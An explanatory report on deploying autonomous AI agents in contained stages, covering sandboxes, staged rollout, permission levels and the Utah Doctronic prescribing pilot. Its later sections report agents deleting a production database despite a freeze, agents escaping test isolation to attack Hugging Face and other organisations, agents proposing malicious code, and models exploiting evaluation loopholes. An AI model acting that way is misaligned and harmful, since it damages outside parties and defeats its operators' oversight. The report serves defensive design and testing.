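# Deploying autonomous AI in contained stages: isolation, gradual rollout and points of human intervention

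## What contained and staged deployment means, and which risks it addresses

In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that is allowed to renew prescriptions a doctor has already written. In the first phase of the trial, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second phase, which Doctronic can enter only after meeting agreed benchmarks, the system is allowed to send renewals directly to the pharmacist, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

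In a contained and staged deployment, an organisation gives an AI system the power to act but limits what the system can touch, starts with few cases or close supervision, and keeps points in the process where a person or a fixed rule can stop it. The planned removal of supervision may happen late or not at all. About three months into the Utah trial, for example, every request still needed a clinician's authorisation, according to the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

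### Basic terms, and two kinds of sandbox

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps and change things outside itself. For example, a model that looks up a patient's record, asks about side effects and sends an order to the pharmacy is an agent in this sense, but a model that only explains what a blood-pressure drug does is not.

A *module* is a part of the work with its own task, permissions and limits, which operators can stop without stopping the rest. Renewing prescriptions could be one module and booking appointments another. An *autonomy level* defines which steps (investigating, approving, acting) the system may take without a person. When Doctronic's system moves from the first phase to the second, it investigates as before, but a doctor no longer approves each renewal.

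The word "sandbox" causes confusion because people use it for two unrelated things. In engineering, a *sandbox* is a technical enclosure that limits which files, networks, accounts and tools a system can reach. A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement that suspends certain rules for a limited, supervised trial, but does not itself isolate the system technically.

Utah's contract with Doctronic, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), contains both a regulatory sandbox and a technical one. Under the regulatory sandbox, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce named rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct for 12 months, and only for prescription renewals. All other law stays in force, including a patient's right to sue. In a clause on cybersecurity, Doctronic also agrees to keep its testing systems separate from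 the live ones, a technical measure that doesn't depend on the state suspending any rules.

A technical sandbox keeps a system away from real patients and servers, while a regulatory sandbox legally allows it to reach them for a limited time. A prescribing AI described as "in the sandbox" may therefore already be able to harm patients.

Limits written into a contract can also be mistaken for isolation. Doctronic may renew only the drugs on an agreed list, but the list alone doesn't prevent the software from renewing others. If it did renew one, the state could pursue a breach of contract, but the patient would still have the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances, which would block the prohibited action itself if they work.

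### Three ways of limiting harm

Isolation limits what a system can reach. Engineers use the term *blast radius* for everything that one fault or wrong action can damage before somebody stops it. An agent that can restart a single web server has a small blast radius, but giving it an administrator's password for the whole data centre makes the blast radius enormous, even if the agent never misuses the password.

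Staging limits how many cases a fault can affect while the system's reliability is still unknown. The most cautious first stage is a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases but its outputs are recorded and not used. A *canary release* goes further and sends a small share of live traffic to the new version. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service that receives the change "the canary" and the rest "the control". A difference in errors between them points to the change rather than to something that affects both, such as heavy traffic.

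In a *staged rollout*, the operator releases the system to more cases, more sites or more powers step by step, and each step depends on meeting a condition called a *gate*. Someone has to write the gate down beforehand, because otherwise the people who want to expand will tend to decide that any result was good enough. Utah's office describes its pilots as advancing on evidence rather than on schedule, so a missed benchmark stops the advance. If a fault still appears, a *rollback* returns the service to its previous version or state, which works well for software but poorly when a patient has already taken a medicine.

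An *intervention point* is a fixed place in a process where a person or a rule can stop, change or redirect an action. Examples include a doctor's sign-off on renewals and an automatic rule that halts a rollout when errors pass a threshold. *Escalation* means that the system itself hands a matter to a person instead of acting. In the Utah pilots, the system must escalate when, for example, a patient's identity or record does not match, or a condition seems to be getting worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, which is a sensible precaution since the company has to provide a doctor's time for every escalation.

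How well an intervention point works depends on how carefully the person there checks the system's output. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as *automation bias*. For example, a doctor approving the five-hundredth correct prescription renewal in a row may not read it very closely.

### A simple relation for expected harm

How these means fit together is easier to see in a formula:

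**expected harm = cases exposed per day × fault rate × harm per fault × days until it is stopped**

A hypothetical system renews 2,000 prescriptions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A wrong renewal puts the patient in hospital for half a day on average, and 30 days pass before anyone notices the fault and stops it. The expected harm is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 30, or 30 days in hospital across all patients. Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them to a tenth reduces the total to 3 days, and cutting three of them to a tenth reduces it to 0.03 days.

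| Means | Factor it lowers | In the prescription example |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Cases exposed per day | Start with 200 renewals a day instead of 2,000 |
| Isolation | Harm per fault | Give the system no means of changing doses or ordering riskier drugs |
| Intervention point after the action | Days until the fault is stopped | Pharmacists report errors, and a rule suspends the system |
| Intervention point before the action | Fault rate, counting only faults that get through | A doctor checks each renewal |

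Intervention points mostly limit how long a fault runs, but a check before each action also prevents some faults altogether. If the doctor catches 80% of the wrong renewals, the rate that reaches patients drops from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. None of the three measures improves the model itself, because that requires training, testing and repair.

Engineers who run large services already assess failures in roughly this way. Google Cloud advises them to ask what percentage of users a failure affected, how often they expect it to occur and how long it took to detect. Those questions cover three of the four factors, although stopping a fault takes longer than detecting it because someone still has to decide what to do and then do it. The remaining factor, harm per fault, varies widely in medicine, where a wrong prescription renewal can cause anything from a wasted trip to the pharmacy to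 internal bleeding.

The formula treats its factors as independent, which is not quite true. Suppose staff notice the problem only after three patients have received a wrong renewal. That takes a day and a half at 2,000 renewals a day and 15 days at 200 a day. Three patients get the wrong drug either way, so the smaller release spreads the harm over a longer period without reducing it. Staging does reduce harm when detection takes a fixed time whatever the volume, as with a monthly audit or a side effect that takes weeks to develop. It also reduces harm when the stage caps the total number of cases and not just the daily rate.

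Some faults also leave no time to intervene. An agent can delete a database in a single action, and stopping the agent afterwards does not restore the data. The useful protections against such actions are withholding the permission, requiring approval beforehand, or keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach.

Nobody knows an autonomous system's fault rate when deployment begins. An early stage is partly a way to measure it while mistakes are still few, so a small release that nobody evaluates loses much of its value.

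### Systemic risk: a hundred hospitals

The arithmetic so far covers one system in one place. *Systemic risk* is the risk that one fault harms many people or organisations, either because they share it or because it spreads between them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risks" more broadly, to include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, but the narrower meaning is the one that matters for containment.

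If a hundred hospitals each have an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year, and the systems have nothing in common, the expected number of failures is one a year. No hospital has a failure in about 37% of years, exactly one does in another 37%, and five or more do in roughly one year out of 300. The chance that all hundred fail in the same year is 0.01 to the hundredth power, which is too small to plan for.

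Suppose instead that all hundred hospitals use the same model, with a single flaw that causes either all of them to fail or none. Each hospital still faces a 1% risk, and the expected number of failures is still one a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all hundred fail together. When several systems fail together because they share a component, it is called a *common-mode failure*.

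Failures that happen together do more harm than the same number of failures at different times. When one hospital's system fails, patients can go to another hospital and staff can borrow help, but neither is possible when every hospital has the same problem at once. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail together. The expected yearly harm is then about 2 units with independent systems and 100 with the shared one, even though the expected number of failures is the same.

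Real hospitals will usually fall between these extremes. But if only half of each hospital's 1% comes from a shared component and the rest from its own equipment, the figure is still about 51 units, most of it due to the shared component.

A hospital cannot tell from its own records which of the two situations it is in. In 99 years out of 100 the shared system looks safer, because nothing fails anywhere. Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026) argue similarly in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* that, in real deployments, one institution may see only a fragment of a wider failure, and a single flawed model, changed threshold or interface update can produce the same error at many sites. Their article is a preprint without peer review and offers a conceptual argument, not new measurements. It draws on documented cases, including a vendor's widely used sepsis predictor that performed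 poorly when outside researchers tested it. Such failures are slower and harder to notice than a hundred hospitals failing at once, but in both cases the same flaw is copied to many sites.

The same problem can make staging ineffective. If a hundred hospitals start small trials of the same new version on the same morning, each with 50 patients a day, together they expose 5,000 patients a day to any fault it has.

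### Where the practice comes from

Researchers have tested new drugs in stages for decades. They typically give a drug to a few dozen people to look for obvious dangers, then to several hundred, and then to a larger group, often thousands. Poor results at one phase can end the programme. The comparison with AI is imperfect because software can change partway through, while a drug remains the same molecule from the first phase to the last. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", meaning that once a clinic has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to alter it significantly with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

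Staged deployment takes the idea of gradual release from software engineering. The article *canary analysis* (2018), in *acmqueue*, traces the term "canary" to the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who in 1913 proposed bringing a caged canary into mines to detect dangerous gases. In software, engineers deploy a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluate it. The process may then continue the release, reverse it or alert a person.

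The third model is the training of doctors, who treat patients under supervision and gain independence as they prove trustworthy. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for clinical AI, according to TechTarget. The analogy suits a system that works under review first and alone later. It fits the example of the hundred hospitals less well, because a flaw in an AI model is present wherever the model runs instead of staying mostly with one doctor, as a trainee's bad habit does.

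### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

A chatbot's mistake normally has to pass through a human reader before it does damage, so the reader is a built-in point of intervention. Agents with write access to live systems act without that check. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the move to agents that work in persistent environments with files, terminals, browsers and permissions, and they observe that safety becomes harder when a model's outputs are actions with side effects. Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release.

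## Dividing the work into modules and setting what each may do

If testing before release can miss a dangerous capability, an organisation cannot be sure it knows everything its AI system can do. It can still control what the system can access, but it has to assess each possible action separately. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In practice, reviewers list the actions, sort them, group them into modules and set limits for each module.

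### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should cover everything the system could do with the tools and accounts it holds, including actions nobody intends it to take. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives a checklist of twelve classes of action. They range from reading records and drafting text for a person, through updating case notes, merging code, notifying customers and blocking cards, to creating further agents or giving them credentials. That last class is easy to overlook, because whatever the new agent does will not appear on the original agent's list.

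Tool names alone are too coarse for setting permissions, since one tool can do several things depending on its settings. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents use by how far someone could undo a mistake. When they reviewed the ratings, their AI assistant proposed "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page, missing an option that writes the results to a file.

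They use five classes, shown here with illustrative examples:

| Class | What undoing takes | Default permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act alone | Reading a server log |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a room that has a cancellation fee |
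| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Changing who can log in |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Never act alone | Emailing a file to an outsider |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a backup, the agent has the authority to restore the old state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. Even then, restoring the backup can erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a later edit changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four test files. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits fell on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. These small, constructed tests don't indicate how often this happens in real offices, but they do show that the ability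 to undo an action is a weak reason to let a system act alone.

Raters also disagree about the classes. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft register, and most of the others were stricter. The researchers' software treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible until somebody has examined it, which is a sensible default.

Reversibility deserves more weight than instructions, as an incident in 2025 shows. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how an agent deleted a production database during a publicised trial of a coding platform, despite an explicit freeze on changes. The operators recovered the data from a snapshot. The vendor then separated development data from production data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

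*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) assesses the size of harm by whether an effect stays within the user's own files or reaches other people, and whether the action gives anyone lasting access. Lasting access is worse than it first appears because the person who receives it can use it repeatedly.

An action is easy to check if something independent of the model that took it can verify that it was right. For example, a program can compare the number of records copied with the number in the source. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute because it will probably miss the same errors.

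*Builder, Defender, Breaker* bases a rule for software security work on these properties and two more: how quickly someone must decide, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. An action may run unsupervised if it can be undone automatically and quickly, the possible harm is low, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence over the inputs. Removing duplicate security alerts meets these conditions. If the harm could be high or the action is hard to undo, a person approves each action, provided there is time for a proper review. If the stakes are high and the result is hard to verify, the system only advises. Some attacks move too fast for approval, so a person sets limits beforehand, for example by letting the system block a suspicious source for an hour. Only a person may change those limits. The scheme is based on reasoning and has not been tested, and each organisation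 has to decide for itself what counts as "high".

Asking a person to approve every action invites automation bias, though it would be simpler. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common compromise in which the software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows listed low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. If the categories are too broad, the software blocks safe actions, but making them too narrow produces a long list of rules that someone has to maintain.

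### Grouping actions and giving each module its limits

Actions belong in the same module when they need the same data and carry similar risks. Suppose a clinic's agent can look up opening hours, book appointments and send prescription renewals. If one module handles all three, the clinic must either supervise opening-hours lookups as closely as prescription renewals or supervise the renewals too loosely. With separate modules, the clinic can match its supervision to the risk of each action.

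Each module needs its own identity, meaning an account or cryptographic key that no other module uses. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of approved identities and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. It also recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, issuing credentials that expire when the task is complete, and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

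Spending and rate limits cap the damage a module can do if its permissions turn out to be too generous. A module that may refund up to £50 at a time can still lose any amount if the number of refunds is unlimited. Limiting it to 20 refunds an hour caps the loss at £1,000 an hour. Whoever sets the limits should estimate how long the organisation would take to notice a fault, then choose figures that keep the loss over that time to an amount it can bear.

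Stopping one module can be as simple as removing its identity from the register, so that other services refuse its requests. Operators should practise this and time it. They also need to know what happens to work in progress, because a stop halfway through a transfer can leave money deducted from one account and never added to the other.

### What a system can do and what it may do

A system need not be allowed to do everything it can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, grades an agent's capability and its permissions separately. It compares an agent to an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask first. Google has its own autonomy scale for agents that repair live services.

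| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Run a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | Carry out several steps under supervision |
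| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Act under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first grade a system's capability, which limits the permission it can receive. A C3 system, for example, can receive A3 at most. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permission if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign. At A3, each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have some other safeguard that limits the harm.

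The main example is an agent that looks after a *data pipeline*, a chain of programs that each process the previous one's output, for sensor readings from drilling. When an engineer asks the system to find and fix data gaps, a supervising agent sends the request to a sub-agent that finds the gaps. Another sub-agent reads the job logs to find the cause, and a third starts a repair. Each sub-agent alone rates C3. Together they can pursue a goal through several stages, so the whole system rates C4, and grading only the sub-agents would have set the ceiling too low.

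ExxonMobil nevertheless runs the system at A3. The repair is often a *backfill job*, which loads data missing from an earlier period. If the job loads the wrong values, programs further down the pipeline will use them in calculations, and the errors may go unnoticed. A needless job can also waste a lot of computing power. A supervisor therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can step in or reverse an action. The system also passes the requesting user's identity to each tool, limits how often an agent can repeat a loop, and keeps logs that nobody can alter.

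Zheng and colleagues argue that the system can be allowed to act partly because its repairs are reversible, but that it needs supervision because it could corrupt downstream data. These reasons are consistent only if somebody catches mistakes early. Engineers can delete the rows that a bad job wrote, but an automatic report may already have used them. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the job can move from R1 to R3 within hours.

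Giving the agent more permission would be easier to justify if it wrote to a copy first, a separate program compared the result with the original sensor readings, and operators had tested restoring every affected table. The company could start by letting the agent run small backfills without approval while still requiring approval for large ones. Giving it less permission would make sense if the rollback were unreliable or nobody could verify the repairs. Zheng and colleagues consider A2 workable too, with the agent recommending a job and an engineer running it. Moving between A2 and A3 requires no new capability grade, so an organisation can start at A2, move to A3 after improving its rollback, and return to A2 if conditions worsen.

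The company's second example rates lower on both scales, at C3 and, because it only advises, A2. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement that no outside record can confirm, and nobody can correct a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues describe their own employer's decisions and publish no error rates or incident counts for either system. The examples make the reasoning clear, but they can't show whether A3 prevented harm that A4 would have caused.

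### Separating reasoning from execution

Permission levels only work if the model cannot bypass them, so writing the rules into its instructions is not enough. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that doing so cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, with rates for individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. The test was hard to pass with instructions alone because the models could not see the company records needed to tell whether an action broke the rules, but real companies also keep such facts in separate records.

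*Parallax* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. The reasoning part has no access to files, the network or tools, and can only propose actions. A separate part, which contains no language model, validates each proposal and carries it out. If an attacker takes over the reasoning part, for instance through instructions hidden in an email, the attacker can still only propose actions. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has a similar division, with one process handling untrusted data and another holding the privileges. Google puts an execution gateway between its repair agents and its live systems for much the same purpose. Network and machine isolation must close every other route, or the model can bypass the gateway.

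The executing part can then apply checks in ordinary code:

- Is the drug, file, database table or web address on the approved list?
- Is the amount, or the number of actions this hour, below the limit?
- Has the system confirmed a saved copy of whatever it is about to change?
- Did a named person approve this exact action, and is the approval still valid?
- Has the agent already read confidential data, so that an outgoing message now needs approval?

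The last check depends on the agent's history as well as its current request. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines a policy as a function of everything the agent has done so far and of facts shared across all agents, such as who has opened which category of data. The function should always give the same answer to the same inputs. Otherwise it could permit a sequence of actions one day and block it the next, and an auditor could not tell which decision followed the rules.

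Fixed checks miss some problems, though. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that simple connection rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address but not from sending too much information to an approved one. Code can confirm that a renewed blood-pressure drug is on the list and that its dose hasn't changed, but it won't recognise the patient's new cough as a side effect. The executing part also holds all the real powers, so it should be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

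### How large a module should be

Small modules are easier to test, and stopping one interrupts less of the work. ExxonMobil limits each sub-agent's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because it does not trust current models with longer ones. But every division adds a handover, where information can be lost. If an important detail has a 98% chance of surviving each handover, it has about a 94% chance of surviving three and an 82% chance of surviving ten.

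Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this loss with the opposite problem, that models get worse as the text they must keep in view grows longer. They measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task. Their model puts the break-even point at a task depth of 10 and predicts that splitting the work will do better at depths of 20, 50 and 100. The break-even figure is specific to that task and shouldn't be treated as a general rule. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a less encouraging analysis by Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Splitting the work often brought little improvement over a single agent, and incomplete context was among the fourteen kinds of failure they identified.

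Both comparisons concern how well the work gets done. An organisation may reasonably accept somewhat worse performance so that it can stop the dangerous part separately. It can also reduce the loss by replacing free-text summaries with a fixed form, such as one with compulsory fields for allergies and current dose and a link to the original record.

Some actions should stay in the same module, however small the other modules are. If one module cancels an old prescription and another issues its replacement, stopping the second module between those two steps leaves the patient with neither prescription.

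### How modular designs fail

Modules that look separate on a diagram can share a single *credential*, the password or key that proves who is asking. Anyone who steals it gains the powers of every module that uses it, and operators can't cancel it for one module without cutting off the rest. A reviewer can spot sharing when several modules act under the same account name in the logs, or when there are more running modules than registered identities. The reviewer can confirm it by revoking one module's key in a test environment and seeing whether another module stops working.

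Trust between modules causes a different problem. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access, and other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Reviewers can look for modules that act on a message without checking the original record. To test for this, they can plant a false statement in a test environment, such as "invoice approved" when the invoice register shows it was not, and see whether the payment module pays.

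Permissions also accumulate. Someone adds access for an urgent job and nobody removes it, or the software keeps relying on an old approval after circumstances have changed. A reviewer should compare today's permissions with those at launch and ask who approved each addition. Warning signs include access that a module hasn't used for months, a grant with no expiry date, and no review since launch.

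Harmful sequences made of safe steps are the hardest to spot, because each step passes its own check. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises everything and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, yet confidential salary data leaves the company. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) similarly notes that the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet.

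Reviewers therefore have to examine the whole set of permissions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when the same agent has one add-on that can read files and another that can send data over the network, even though each passes inspection alone. Whether harm follows also depends on the model, since some of the nine models in that study carried out the full dangerous sequence while others almost always refused. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof does not establish how often this occurs, but it does show that certifying each part is not enough to certify the system. When agents come from different organisations, nobody may be able to see the whole set of permissions.

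Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to attach a list of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them could go and where the tool's own rules allow:

**destinations of the result = tool's limit ∩ destinations of input 1 ∩ destinations of input 2 ∩ …**

The symbol ∩ means "only what both lists contain". If the web figures may appear on screen or go out by email, but the salaries may only appear on screen, then a summary of both may only appear on screen. The model can't restore the permission to email it by rewording it.

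Across 82 test tasks and five models, this rule reduced the share of successful attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the models still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. The results depended heavily on who described what each tool does. In one comparison, the system blocked every attack with expert descriptions but only 27.3% with naive ones. The system also tracks only data that passes through its checkpoint, so an agent that can run scripts directly on the machine may be able to move the salaries without being tracked.

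## Isolating the system and testing that the isolation holds

A checkpoint controls only what passes through it, so if an agent can run its own scripts, operators also need to enclose everything those scripts could reach. On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published advice on how to do this, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

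Reports of the NCSC's advice differ on which agents need a sandbox. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, and Professional Security, in *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, report that all agents do, while Infosecurity Magazine ties the recommendation to higher-risk deployments. The difference hardly matters for an agent that can run code or change live records, since most organisations would call that high-risk.

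### The layers of a sandbox

| Layer | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate container or machine | Reading or changing other programs' files | The agent sends data out over the network |
| No network access except to listed addresses | Contacting strangers or other internal systems | The agent misuses a listed service |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | Using access after the task or for another purpose | The agent misuses its access during the task |
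| Synthetic or copied data | Damage to the live records | Copied data leaks |
| Workspace kept apart from the service that runs the model | Tampering with the model or its monitoring | Programs that the agent has already started keep running |

A *container* gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, but shares the core of the operating system with other containers, so a flaw in that core can expose all of them. A *virtual machine* has its own operating system, and dedicated hardware provides even stronger isolation. The NCSC grades this layer on four levels, from an agent running alongside other work with no isolation to one on its own hardware.

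The NCSC recommends denying every network connection by default and listing the exceptions. A list is too coarse for an agent that has to browse the web, but a *proxy*, a program that all the traffic must pass through, can hold any unusual request until a person approves it. The top level of the NCSC's network scale allows no outside connection, and the model runs on local machines. The NCSC suggests a disconnected environment for particularly high-risk work, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, though many business agents would be useless without a connection. The rules should also cover the organisation's internal network, because an agent that can't reach the internet may still be able to reach the payroll server.

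A stolen key can undo the other layers because it works from any machine that can reach the service. The NCSC counts every key, login session and delegated permission available to an agent as part of its blast radius. A key that expires after 15 minutes, rather than a year, is useless to someone who finds it the next day. The proxy can also add the key to each request as it leaves the sandbox, so that the agent never holds a key it could copy.

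If a clinic tests an agent on a copy of its patient files, the agent cannot corrupt the originals, but a leak would be just as serious because the copy describes the same patients. Synthetic data, meaning invented records, also removes the risk of leaking patient data. However, invented records tend to be tidier than real ones, so an agent that handles them well may fail on a real file that lists two dates of birth. A clinic could use synthetic records until the network layer has passed its tests, and copies after that. An agent in live use eventually needs live data, so this layer mainly provides protection during testing.

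Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises separating the agent's workspace and supporting infrastructure from *inference*, the computing that produces the model's output. An agent that takes control of its workspace then has no direct way to alter the model. Operators gain another way to stop the agent, because it receives no new decisions to carry out once they cut the connection.

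The NCSC warns that agents may discover and exploit weaknesses in these controls, so it recommends several layers and regular configuration checks. Extra layers add less protection than they appear to if one administrator's account controls them all.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

An instruction such as "do not contact outside systems" is text that the model processes along with the task, the files it reads and the results from its tools. The instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't rule it out, as the *Policy-Invisible Violations* experiment found. A network rule blocks the connection whatever the model writes.

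During long tasks, an agent can also lose track of restrictions it was given at the start, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and the software around it summarizes the earlier parts. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions. It also warns that agents may interpret goals literally. An agent told to reduce the number of open support tickets could close them all without answering them.

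Well-written instructions are still useful because they prevent misunderstandings that a firewall would not catch. Turner reports that they should state the agent's goal, the actions it may take and when it must stop and ask. The NCSC wants technical controls alongside instructions and is equally wary of relying on a model's built-in safeguards, which can fail or be bypassed.

### Programs that act on the agent's output

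Isolating only the agent may not be enough. For example, a sandboxed agent might save scripts to a shared folder, and a program on a live server might run every script in that folder each night. The scripts would then run with all the server's permissions, even though the agent never left its sandbox. The NCSC tells organisations to consider everything an agent could access or influence, which in this case includes the server.

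To find such links, a reviewer can list each kind of output the agent produces and every program that reads it, noting what the program does with the output and whose account it runs under. A program that only displays plain text is rarely a concern. One that runs code, pays invoices or sends messages should either run inside the enclosure or check the agent's output as strictly as it would check input from an untrusted source. A person can also be a link, such as a technician who pastes the agent's commands into a live system without reading them.

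### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. This happened in July, during internal cybersecurity tests, and the agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

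The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The NCSC now advises operators to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. That might have shortened the delay, but only if the agents' traffic had left by a traceable route.

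OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that follows the agents' reasoning. Speed is a good argument for automatic shutdown: Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, which covers earlier guidance, notes that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. But the AI monitor can miss things too, so it doesn't replace the network rules.

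Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If the testers had checked the configuration before the first run, they might have found the mistake.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had deliberately given its test agents internet access, so the incidents there in July did not involve an escape. CIR Magazine reports 19 instances across 10 test runs that month in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source software project, and the project's human maintainer refused it. AISI's own monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, and the institute found no evidence of real-world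 harm. Scientific American reports that most of the behaviour came from an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a little from one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests are running, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. The change in monitoring suggests that AISI's earlier monitoring was too slow to interrupt a run. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after the incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

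OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, and Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment. In several cases, an outside firm called Irregular was testing the agents. TechRadar also quotes Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, who says calling these agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". He has a point, because people decided what the agents could reach.

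The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened in cybersecurity tests, and some of the agents had reduced safeguards, including, according to OpenAI, those that attacked Hugging Face. This makes the incidents poor evidence of how often a booking agent with its normal safeguards would try to escape. AISI describes the affected runs as a small number, but its figures don't give a rate without the total number of runs.

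The incidents show that experienced teams can be wrong about their own boundaries. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes that the NCSC's advice also addresses small and medium-sized organisations. These usually have fewer specialists to notice a mistake. Their agents may also be able to do harm without escaping, because a business agent may start with real credentials and customers' records, while a test agent working on invented data has to get out before it can hurt anyone.

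### Testing the boundary before relying on it

*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, recommends testing emergency shutdown and using credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It does not cover live systems, but the same checks make sense for them. The pass conditions below are suggestions, not official requirements.

| Check | What the tester does | Pass condition |
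|---|---|---|
| Forbidden connections | Tries unlisted outside addresses and internal machines from the agent's workspace | Every attempt fails and appears in the log, while a listed address still works |
| Revoked credentials | Revokes each key and session, then uses it for a harmless request | Every service refuses within the time limit, even in sessions that were already open |
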